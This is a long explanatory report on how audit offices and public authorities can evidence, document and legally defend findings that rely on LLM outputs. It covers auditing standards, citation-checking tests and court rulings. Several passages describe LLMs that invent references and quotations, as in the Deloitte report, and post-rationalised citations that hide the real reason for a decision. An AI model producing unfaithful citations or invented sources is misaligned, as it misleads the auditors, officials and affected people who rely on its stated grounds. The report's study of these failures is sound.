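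Her access also depends on her role. As a user, she can rerun a file and read her own office's logs, but as an examiner she relies on the ministry and its supplier for the prompts, logs and test results, and for a copy of the system to experiment on.

Many audit offices both use AI and audit governments' use of it. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports on the 25th congress of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices. More than 60 offices answered a survey for the congress, and 90% of them planned to integrate AI into their audits. Gareth Davies, who heads the UK's National Audit Office (NAO), described using machine learning to analyse fraud risk and generative AI to review board minutes. He added that auditors must scrutinise governments' own AI systems. The ECA Journal (2026) summarises the view of Jorg Petrovič, the member of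 the European Court of Auditors responsible for its AI strategy. He thinks the court's staff need to use AI themselves if they are to examine how other bodies use it.

### What the auditing standards require

INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100* (2025), the basic standard for public-sector audits, defines evidence as any information that an auditor uses to determine whether the subject of the audit meets the criteria. The evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It must also be appropriate, meaning relevant, valid and reliable. The European Court of Auditors uses a similar test of sufficiency in *Audit evidence*, part of its methodology, which requires enough evidence to persuade a "reasonable person".

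The working papers must allow an experienced auditor with no prior knowledge of the audit to understand the procedures, the evidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind significant judgements. For compliance audits, which check whether a body followed the rules, INTOSAI's *ISSAI 4000* (2019) also requires a clear and direct link between each finding and its evidence. The papers must also show why the team chose its method of analysis.

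Auditors of financial statements follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which contain the same two ideas, evidence (ISA 500) and documentation (ISA 230). The standards are meant to provide what IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* calls reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements contain no material misstatement.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets similar requirements in its Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book. Auditors must also assess whether information from a computer is complete and accurate enough for its purpose, whoever extracted it. The Yellow Book divides a fully developed finding into the criteria, the condition, the cause and the effect. In the road repair case, the criterion is the rule that requirements must be proportionate, and the condition is the 30-kilometre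 clause. The cause might be an old template that the town copied without thinking, and the effect might be that firms using four other plants could not bid. The LLM's alert supplies the condition and suggests a possible effect, but the auditor has to establish the criterion, the cause and the actual effect.

The alert could count as evidence under INTOSAI's broad definition, but it would be poor evidence. If only 15% of alerts are true, as in the earlier screening example, an unchecked alert is probably false. The clause, a map of the region's asphalt plants and an engineer's calculation of how fast asphalt cools are much stronger evidence. The town can also dispute each of them separately, which matters because INTOSAI expects auditors to discuss preliminary findings with the body under audit.

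Running the LLM again adds little evidence. INTOSAI lists reperformance, in which an auditor independently repeats a procedure, among the ways to obtain evidence. A second run of the same model on the same file is not independent, since a model that misses an exception once will probably miss it again, so matching answers may all repeat the same mistake.

A better comparison is with an outside expert. Under INTOSAI's rules, the audit office remains solely responsible for its report, but auditors can use an expert's work if they obtain evidence of the expert's competence and independence and of the quality of the work. An office can similarly measure an LLM's competence on a reference set. But an engineer can accurately explain how she calculated a cooling time even if her conclusion about the asphalt is wrong. If auditors ask an LLM how it reached an answer, it generates more text, which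 may or may not describe how it produced that answer.

### The UK guidance on AI in audit files

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates the firms that audit companies. Its guidance does not bind public audit offices, but it is much more detailed about AI than the general standards. The FRC (2025) issued its first guidance on AI in June 2025, together with a review of how the six largest firms certify new technology. In March 2026 it added guidance on generative AI and on agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The March 2026 guidance is the first of its kind from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

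FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) separates the firm's central records from the file for each audit. The central records hold general information, such as how the tool works, how the firm tested it and what training staff receive. The audit file contains the tool's version, the prompts and data the team entered, the reasons for using the tool, the steps taken to make sure the input was complete, and how the team used the output.

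If the team ran the tool several times, it may record key aspects of every run or only of the last. Recording only the last is risky with an LLM. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless tender on each run. An auditor who runs it up to five times, stopping if an alert appears, has a 41% chance of getting one (1 − 0.9⁵). A file that contains only the last run would omit any clean results before it.

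The FRC also accepts less documentation of a research tool if the team checks all its outputs against the cited sources, because the tool then matters less. This is sensible for the statements the tool produced, but it does not help with facts the tool left out.

### Whether anyone has to explain the model itself

INTOSAI's documentation rules concern the auditor's reasoning. If the LLM only located the asphalt clause and the auditor did the rest, an outsider can follow the whole finding without knowing the model's parameters.

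The FRC defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and distinguishes this from understanding its inner workings. An approximate explanation of how inputs influence outputs can be enough. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows a firm to use a component even if it cannot inspect the internal logic or get outside assurance about it, although the firm may then need to test the component more. The FRC also suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought, but researchers dispute whether this reliably describes what led to the output.

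A hypothetical case in the 2025 guidance shows what an explanation of behaviour can add. A firm uses AI to find unusual journal entries, the individual postings in a company's accounts. The tool flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their description and posting time. The auditors confirm that the values are correct, then realise that the other entries with the same description, which the tool treated as normal, may be the odd ones. They investigate and find that someone had recorded genuine transactions under the wrong description. A link to each flagged entry would have let the auditors confirm its value, but it would not have led them to the entries the tool did not flag.

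Auditors need to explain more when a finding rests on the output itself. Du describes an Indian audit of tree plantations that auditors could not reach, in which AI models estimated tree height, species and canopy density from satellite images. An auditor can open the image, but she cannot read a tree's height from it as she can read a price in a contract. To rely on the estimate, the audit office would have to show how far such estimates differ from measurements on the ground. Similarly, if an office reports that 14% of contracts contain restrictive clauses because an LLM labelled them that way, an outsider would need the definition of a restrictive clause, the prompt, the reference set and the error rates to judge that figure. The outsider would still not need an account of the model's internal calculations.

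In 2021, GAO published an accountability framework for auditors who examine other agencies' systems, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK had already produced a joint paper on auditing machine learning, dated 24 November 2020 (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). They drew on pilot audits and earlier audits of ordinary software, according to a summary by Germany's audit office (Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*). Jan Roar Beckstrom, a co-author from Norway's audit office, warned of "mass production of incorrect or discriminatory decisions" (Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*).

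The five offices identified neglect of transparency as one of the main problems, according to NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. Brazil's audit office has since joined the work, and the six offices now offer a catalogue of risks and expected controls. The catalogue covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, control of changes, and monitoring in use, as listed in NAO's *AI auditing tool*. An agency can provide evidence on all of these without tracing how individual parameters affect an answer.

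Explainability still matters to an examiner. At the INTOSAI congress, Beckstrom listed "Is the system transparent and explainable?" among the questions auditors should ask. A benefit claimant may need to know which fact led to a refusal, and an examiner can criticise a ministry that cannot identify it. But that criticism rests on a judgement about what the particular use requires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability, transparency and explainability as separate properties, and counts the documents and logs that outsiders need to review a system as part of auditability. A ministry could therefore run a system that auditors can examine thoroughly even though nobody can fully explain it.

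### Three tests of a citation

Most of an LLM-assisted finding depends on citations to documents, so auditors need a way to tell good citations from bad ones. A citation is bad if the passage does not exist, if it does not support the statement, or if the answer did not depend on it.

An alert on the town's tender might read, "Section 4.2 requires an asphalt plant within 30 kilometres, and only one plant in the region meets this condition." It cites section 4.2 of the technical specification.

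Software can check whether the cited passage exists. Before the LLM receives the file, the office divides the text into numbered passages. Afterwards, a program confirms that each cited number is in the file and that any quotation matches the stored text. A hypothetical firm in the FRC's 2026 guidance uses stable identifiers of this kind, which help its tool cite consistently and make the citations easier for people to check. The program should allow for small scanning errors in words but not in numbers. The alert passes this check because section 4.2 exists.

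To check support, the auditor has to read the passage. Section 4.2 requires a plant within 30 kilometres, so it supports the first half of the alert. It does not give the number of plants, so it does not support the second half. That half is true in the earlier example, where only one plant lay within 30 kilometres, but the auditor has to add a map or a register of plants as evidence before she can use it.

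She also has to look beyond the cited passage. If an annex allows bidders to use a mobile plant instead, section 4.2 still supports the first half of the alert, but the alert misrepresents the tender as a whole.

Researchers usually report two figures for how well citations support a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. If checkers find that nine of a summary's twelve citations support their statements, and that seven of its ten statements are fully supported, its precision is 75% and its recall is 70%. Neither figure measures whether the summary leaves out relevant facts.

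People can do this checking, but it takes time. At four citations per alert and three minutes per citation, checking all 5,850 alerts from the screening example would take 1,170 hours. In his ECA Journal editorial, Gaston Moonen gives the volume of AI output as one reason reviewing it is "daunting". An office can use a second LLM to screen the citations, but it should first have people label a sample to measure how often the second LLM approves bad citations.

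To test whether part of an output depends on a passage, a tester removes the passage and runs the model again. In the earlier experiment on this file, deleting the asphalt clause only reduced the number of alerts in 20 runs from 18 to 17, so the decision to raise an alert hardly depended on the clause. Suppose the sentence about 30 kilometres appeared in 16 of the original runs and in none after the deletion. That sentence would have depended on the clause, which was the model's only source for the distance.

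| Test | How the office runs it | Result for section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The passage exists | Software looks up the passage number and compares any quotation | Pass |
| It supports the statement | A person reads the passage against each part of the statement | Pass for the distance, fail for the number of plants |
| The answer depended on it | A tester removes the passage and reruns the file | Pass for the sentence about distance, fail for the decision to raise an alert |

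Twenty runs give only a rough answer. The fall from 18 to 17 is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With 200 runs of each version and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to between 6 and 7 points.

Duplicate passages can also mislead the tester. If the tender notice repeats the distance limit, deleting section 4.2 alone may not change the output, because the model can still find the limit in the notice. The tester has to delete each passage separately and then both together. With ten retrieved passages there are 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), too many to run for every alert.

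*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) offers a shortcut. It removes random groups of passages or sentences and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where p is the probability of the original answer and each x is 1 if a passage is present and 0 if it is missing. A large b means that the answer depended heavily on that passage. The method assumes that most answers depend on only a few passages, which keeps the number of runs manageable. It also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which an office can get from a model on its own servers but not always from a vendor. The simple sum may also miss cases where either of two duplicate passages would have been enough.

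### Experiments on citation accuracy

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search services (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The answers that seemed most fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. This is worrying for an audit office because staff would be most inclined to trust those answers. The services have changed greatly since 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

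Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran a similar test on legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, all of which retrieved documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, in 43%. Retrieval helped, but the tools still hallucinated, although some of the marketing had suggested they were "hallucination-free".

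These results come from an earlier generation of products, so an office should not use them to estimate the error rate of a tool it buys in 2026. The definition of an error is still useful because it includes citing a real case for a rule the court never stated, which checking only that the case exists would miss.

The medical notes that Ontario's auditors examined contained invented details. This is more recent evidence of the same problem, but it comes from a different task.

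An office can estimate the current error rate in its own files with little work. If staff check 300 randomly chosen citations and find 6 that do not support their statements, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. They should report invented passages and unsupported statements separately, because software can block almost all invented passages.

There is less evidence on whether models use the passages they cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. Faithfulness is harder to establish than correctness, because a model may already have an answer from its training and attach a passage that happens to match, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of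 citations were unfaithful, but that maximum may not apply to other systems.

An office can test for post-rationalisation with questions whose answers the model may have memorised, such as the legal minimum tender period. The tester first asks the question without any documents. If the model answers "10 days", she asks again with a copy of the law in which she has changed the number to 14. If the model still answers "10 days" and cites the altered law, it is answering from memory. With the real law, its citation would look correct until parliament changed the period.

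A post-rationalised citation can still be good evidence for an auditor using an LLM, because the cited clause is in the file whether or not the model relied on it. But it is a serious fault when the auditor is examining another agency's LLM, because it can hide the real reason for a decision. For example, a welfare ministry's system might cite a missing payslip whenever it refuses an application, when the refusals actually depend on the applicants' postcodes.

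### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that contained invented references. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which a partly automated system penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations.

Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment about Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. In October the department posted a corrected version, which kept 127 of the 141 original sources and disclosed that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment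 of its fee.

Looking up all 141 references would have caught the problem and, at five minutes each, taken one person less than 12 hours. The check would have been necessary even with a low error rate. If a tool invented only 2% of its references, a list of 141 would have a 94% chance of containing at least one invented reference (1 − 0.98¹⁴¹).

Rudge observed that in places the corrected version replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. If he was right, the new references could pass the first two citation tests, but Deloitte had not based its original claims on them.

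The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be reasonable, since a review of an IT system also relies on interviews, system documents and tests, and the academic references may have been background. But readers of the report could not tell whether the findings depended on those references. Working papers that met INTOSAI's standard would show this, because they would link each finding to evidence the team had before publication.

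### What a source trail leaves out

The FRC's board minutes example shows a limit to how far an office can rely on citations. A hypothetical firm uses an LLM to summarise a company's board minutes. The firm numbers the passages and requires a citation for everything in the summary. It tells the model to include a matter if in doubt, and has it summarise each meeting separately before looking for themes across the year. Even so, the auditor must read the minutes herself to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made this unnecessary, but was too unsure whether current models would perform consistently enough.

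Citations could not have replaced that reading. Suppose the minutes contain ten matters the auditor needs to know about, and the summary covers seven. Every statement has a citation, and every citation supports its statement, so citation precision and recall are both 100%. An auditor who follows all seven links will still not learn about the other three matters.

In the FRC's contract example, auditors read less. An LLM extracts signs of risk from a company's contracts, the tool scores each contract, and auditors test those above a threshold. They do not review the tool's classification contract by contract, but they must stay alert for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected. Staying alert is a weak safeguard on its own, because auditors who open only high-scoring contracts see little of the others. Testing a random sample of the low-scoring contracts would provide much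 better evidence.

How much the omissions matter depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Suppose a system reads 400 of the town's contracts and flags 12, and auditors confirm that 5 of those break the law. Each of the five findings can be traced fully to its source. But to conclude that the town's other contracts comply, the auditors need evidence about contracts they have not opened. If the system's recall is 70%, those contracts probably contain about two more violations (5/0.7 − 5).

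INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance for such a conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that, in her opinion, the contracts do or do not comply in all material respects. With limited assurance, she states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that they do not comply. An LLM with unknown recall cannot support a statement of reasonable assurance by itself. Its support for limited assurance is also doubtful, because the auditor may have seen no violations only because the LLM missed most of them.

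A source trail also does not explain why the office chose a particular file. Suppose 200 tenders contain the same unlawful clause, and new firms won 100 of them and established firms the other 100. The system flags 90 of the tenders won by new firms and 45 of those won by established firms. Auditors check all 135 alerts, and every finding is correct. Yet two-thirds of the published violations involve new firms, which won only half of the unlawful tenders. A new firm that loses its contract could fairly ask why the office never looked at its competitor's, and it may raise that question in court.

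To explain why it selected a file, the office needs records of the selection as well as the finding: which files the system read, what score each received, what the threshold was, and who decided to open an audit. It also needs to know the system's recall for each group of suppliers. For some audits, it can choose files by lot, because the draw is then the complete explanation.

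## What courts require

A firm that challenges a public authority's decision involving an LLM in court may complain that the authority did not give adequate reasons, that nobody will explain how the system worked, or that the system's output is not proper evidence. Different law applies to each complaint. Suppose a ministry bans a road builder from public tenders for two years after an LLM flags its bids.

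| The road builder's complaint | Where the law comes from | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "You have not said why you banned us" | Duties to give reasons | The rule, the facts and the evidence for them |
| "We cannot find out how your system works" | Data protection law, the EU's AI Act, freedom of information, rights to a fair procedure | An account of the data the system used and how they affected its output |
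| "The output proves nothing" | Rules of evidence | An expert, test results or separate proof |

The ministry may have a good answer to one of these complaints and none to the others.

### The argument from missing reasons

An authority with a duty to give reasons must tell the person affected why it decided against her, in enough detail for her to decide whether to challenge the decision and for a judge to review it. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own institutions, and many countries place a similar one on their authorities. English law has no general duty, but statutes and judges require reasons for many kinds of decision. American judges reviewing a federal agency's decision normally consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and can overturn the decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if those reasons are inadequate.

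The main legal argument against using LLMs for such decisions builds on this duty:

1. An authority owes a person the reasons on which its decision against her rested.
2. The decision rested on an LLM's output.
3. Nobody can give a faithful account of how the model produced that output.
4. The authority has therefore not met its duty.

The argument is hard to answer if the LLM labelled the road builder's past bids "unreliable" and the official who signed the ban had no other basis for it. She can't explain why the bids received that label. Even if the model also wrote a page of reasons, she doesn't know whether those reasons produced the label. She could check them against the documents and adopt the ones the documents support, but then they would be her own reasons and the decision would no longer rest on the output alone.

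Courts generally care whether an official's stated reasons are genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. But an official can give genuine reasons without recounting everything that led to a decision. Courts rarely ask how she came to notice a problem, provided her stated grounds are real and support the result.

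The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the reasons for a decision include the reasons for every output it relied on. The law does not generally require this. Officials rely on laboratory results without tracing how each reading was produced, as long as someone has shown that the method works. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court accepted that a drug-detection dog's training and certification record can justify searching a vehicle after the dog alerts, although nobody can explain what the dog smelled. But the alert justified only the search, and the charge was based on the chemicals the officer then found.

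A system's record of accuracy is a weaker defence of a decision when the system's output is the whole case. Telling the road builder that the system is right 95% of the time gives the company nothing to dispute about its own bids. This objection applies when an official only signs off on the output, and it weakens as she adds her own grounds for the decision.

Experiments have to test the third premise, but a court may need less than the premise assumes. The tester who replaced the winning firm's name in the town's file learned something about what caused the alert without tracing any calculation inside the model.

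A complete explanation does not make a decision lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no LLM, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed and on benefits for the other half, averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The agency would then claim back benefits to which she was entitled. Anyone could have explained this calculation fully and accurately in a sentence, but in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging could not by itself establish such a debt.

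### When the alert is only a lead

An authority can reply that the second premise is false because its official proved the case independently from documents. The Competition Commission of Pakistan takes this position on its Bid-Rigging Detection System, which will screen tenders for patterns such as bid rotation and sham bids. Its chairman, Farid Ahmad Tarar, told Arab News that the system would generate investigative leads and that every alert would be "independently verified and assessed through due process". If investigators then found emails in which three firms divided up the contracts, the penalty would be based on the emails. The firms could contest that evidence without knowing why the system had picked those tenders.

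This is a good reply if the commission does what its chairman describes. The system had not yet been deployed when he spoke, so there are no cases to check his account against. The commission also describes the system as AI and advanced data analysis and does not mention an LLM.

An auditor can test the reply in a particular case by removing the alert from the file and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the decision. It does for the town's asphalt clause, but it would not if the authority's only evidence of a cartel were an output from the system describing three bids as "unusually similar".

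The authority's record across many cases can also help show whether officials check the alerts independently. In the earlier screening example, only 15% of the alerts were true, so officials who proved each case afresh would drop about 85 of every 100. If they confirmed 80 of every 100, at least 65 of those would be wrong, and a lawyer could fairly argue that nobody had checked them properly.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, similarly looked at practice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This restriction would not have applied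 to SCHUFA's scoring if only the bank had made a decision. But the judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they relied on the German court's description of practice, in which an insufficient score nearly always led to a refusal.

The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions include decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

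If an integrity body's alerts almost always lead to a sanction, it therefore can't rely on an official's signature to put its system outside Article 22. An alert that only opens an investigation, which often ends with no action, is much less like the SCHUFA case. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so an official whose asset declaration an LLM flags has a stronger claim than the road builder. Bodies that investigate crimes come under a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions.

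### What the humanities grants ruling decided

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds research and writing, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting group behind the Veterans Affairs contract tool, had directed the cuts. They acknowledged that they had not examined any applications when deciding which grants to flag, and they used ChatGPT to help write the rationales, according to CBS News.

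Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the staff asked ChatGPT which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) without telling it how they defined the term. The contract tool's prompt also left a key term undefined. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says the agency's acting chair told DOGE that many of the rationales "mischaracterized" the grants, but DOGE overruled him.

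In May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled for the grant holders in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). The judge held that the mass termination was unlawful on three grounds. It violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and it was ultra vires (beyond legal powers) because DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority over selecting and terminating grants without a statute allowing them to. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that the court ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from reallocating the money.

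None of the three holdings prohibits an agency from using an LLM or requires it to explain one. A clerk searching the grant descriptions for forbidden words could have committed the same three violations. The plaintiffs also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious because nobody considered the grants individually. That claim is the closest to the argument from missing reasons, but McMahon's judgment for the plaintiffs did not rest on it.

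The ultra vires ground matters most for integrity bodies because it concerns who made the decision. Congress gave the agency's chair power over these grants, and the chair must normally receive an expert council's recommendation before approving or refusing an application. If a law gives a decision to an audit office's president, and the president signs whatever a contractor's system produces, an affected firm could argue by analogy that the wrong party decided.

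A high rate of agreement alone would not prove that argument. McMahon notes that past chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, after peer reviewers and staff had assessed each proposal. Accepting 80% of a system's alerts is much more suspicious if tests have shown that most of its alerts are false.

### When the selection is unlawful

An authority that tells a firm an alert is only a lead has not explained why it examined that firm's file and not a competitor's. Two Dutch cases show that choosing people for scrutiny can itself be unlawful, though both concerned systems older than today's LLMs.

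The Dutch government used SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. The system combined records from several agencies and issued "risk reports" on people who deserved a closer look, much like the alerts described here. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a risk report had no direct legal effect, but they found that a report still significantly affected the person's private life. Because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, the court and the people concerned could not check how the system had used their data. The judges were also concerned about discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

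In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded back a whole year's benefits or more over small errors. It used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that staff received high scores without any information about what had caused them. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Staff reviewed the selected applications, as they would in Pakistan, but parents without Dutch nationality were more likely to be selected.

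These cases support the rejoinder, but the wrong in them was discrimination or interference with private life, and the missing explanation mattered mostly because it kept that wrong hidden. An integrity body also can't assume that the SyRI ruling applies to everything it does. The SyRI system linked large amounts of personal data about residents, whereas a public tender file contains much less private information and a company's claim to privacy is weaker.

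In the earlier example with 200 unlawful tenders, the system flagged 90% of those won by new firms and 45% of those won by established ones. Discrimination law does not usually protect firms for being new, so a new firm would probably have to argue that the difference was arbitrary. If the same gap separated domestic firms from those based in other EU countries, the office would have a much more serious problem, because EU law prohibits discrimination by nationality. Including the winning firm's name, as the road repair file does, could create such a gap if the model treated foreign-sounding names as suspicious.

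The finding may stand even if a firm successfully challenges how the office chose its files. The asphalt clause is unlawful whoever won the tender, and a court could reject the selection method without declaring the clause lawful. The court may be more willing to set aside a penalty than a factual finding, particularly if the office did not pursue equally guilty competitors.

The firm will find it hard to show any of this, because the recall figures for each group of suppliers are in the office's records, not in the firm's file.

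### What people may learn about the system

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a person may learn about an automated decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given the customer a bad automated assessment. According to the Court, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the required information, but the court enforcing that ruling did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over.

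In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the requirement as explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm.

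The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. An agency can give one without examining the model's internals by following the judges' suggestion and testing how different data would change the result. Suppose an LLM flags an official's asset declaration in 17 of 20 runs. If a tester removes a €40,000 loan from a relative and the LLM then flags the declaration in only 2 of 20 runs, the agency can truthfully tell the official that the alert depended largely on the loan.

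The right leaves a large gap in the work of integrity bodies because it applies only to automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. An official flagged by an alert that really is only a lead cannot use it to learn how the system works. The more convincingly an agency shows that its staff decide for themselves, the less it has to explain about the system that chose whom they investigate. National law can also restrict access to information that would jeopardise an investigation.

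The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds another right. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an authority that takes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when an official has reviewed the output, because the decision does not have to be fully automated. It also requires less information about the system itself. For the asset declaration, the agency would have to say that an LLM had flagged the loan, what the official then checked and the reasons for her decision.

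The right depends on whether the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and much integrity work is not.

| Use of the system | Position under the high-risk list |
|---|---|
| A benefits agency assesses whether people are eligible | Listed |
| A law enforcement body profiles people while investigating crimes | Listed |
| A law enforcement body assesses how reliable evidence is in a criminal investigation | Listed |
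| A tax or customs authority uses a system in administrative proceedings | Not listed as law enforcement |
| A financial intelligence unit analyses reports under anti-money-laundering law | Not listed as law enforcement when the task is administrative |
| An audit office screens tenders for restrictive clauses | No matching entry |

The exclusion for tax, customs and financial intelligence bodies is in recital 59, part of the Act's introductory text, which guides how courts read the list. The exclusion depends on the task as well as the institution, so if an anti-corruption agency both checks asset declarations and investigates bribery, only one of its systems might be on the list. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

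The Act's duties for systems on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so lawyers may argue that it applies earlier. But it is of little use until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, and people should probably not rely on it before December 2027.

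### Secret scores and undisclosed systems

A person may also have a right to information because she needs it to defend herself. The Houston school district used software from the SAS Institute to score teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores or find errors in them.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed one of the teachers' constitutional claims to go to trial and rejected the rest. The surviving claim was that using scores teachers could not verify to dismiss them violated their right to a fair procedure. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to use such scores for dismissals as long as teachers could not verify them, so the case produced no final ruling that secret scores are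 unconstitutional. The judge did note that a court could protect the teachers without exposing the trade secrets of SAS, the company that produced the scores, by overturning the district's policy. Likewise, if an authority bought an LLM whose vendor refuses access, the vendor could keep its secret, but the authority might not be able to use the output against anyone.

Sometimes people do not know whether a system exists. Thomas Elsbury, a British tax adviser, suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, was using generative AI to deal with claims for research and development tax relief. He made a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC eventually said that it would neither confirm nor deny holding the information, because an answer could help people cheat. The Information Commissioner, who handles complaints about such refusals, accepted the refusal.

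In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the requested information. The tribunal found too little evidence that an answer would help fraudsters, and it thought the secrecy could damage taxpayers' trust. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and it did not give any taxpayer an explanation of their own case. However, it makes it harder for a British authority to cite a general fear of fraud as a reason not to disclose whether it uses an LLM. An authority could more easily refuse a request for the prompts or the alert threshold, because a supplier who knew them could word its bids to avoid an alert.

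### Whether a court may hear the output as evidence

When an LLM leads an auditor to an unlawful clause, this raises no problem of evidence in court, because the auditor presents the clause itself. The situation is different if an authority accuses three road builders of submitting sham bids and its main evidence is an LLM's conclusion that the same person wrote all three bids. A human expert who gave this opinion in a US federal court would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is less clear what the court would require if a clerk who knows nothing about the system submitted the printout.

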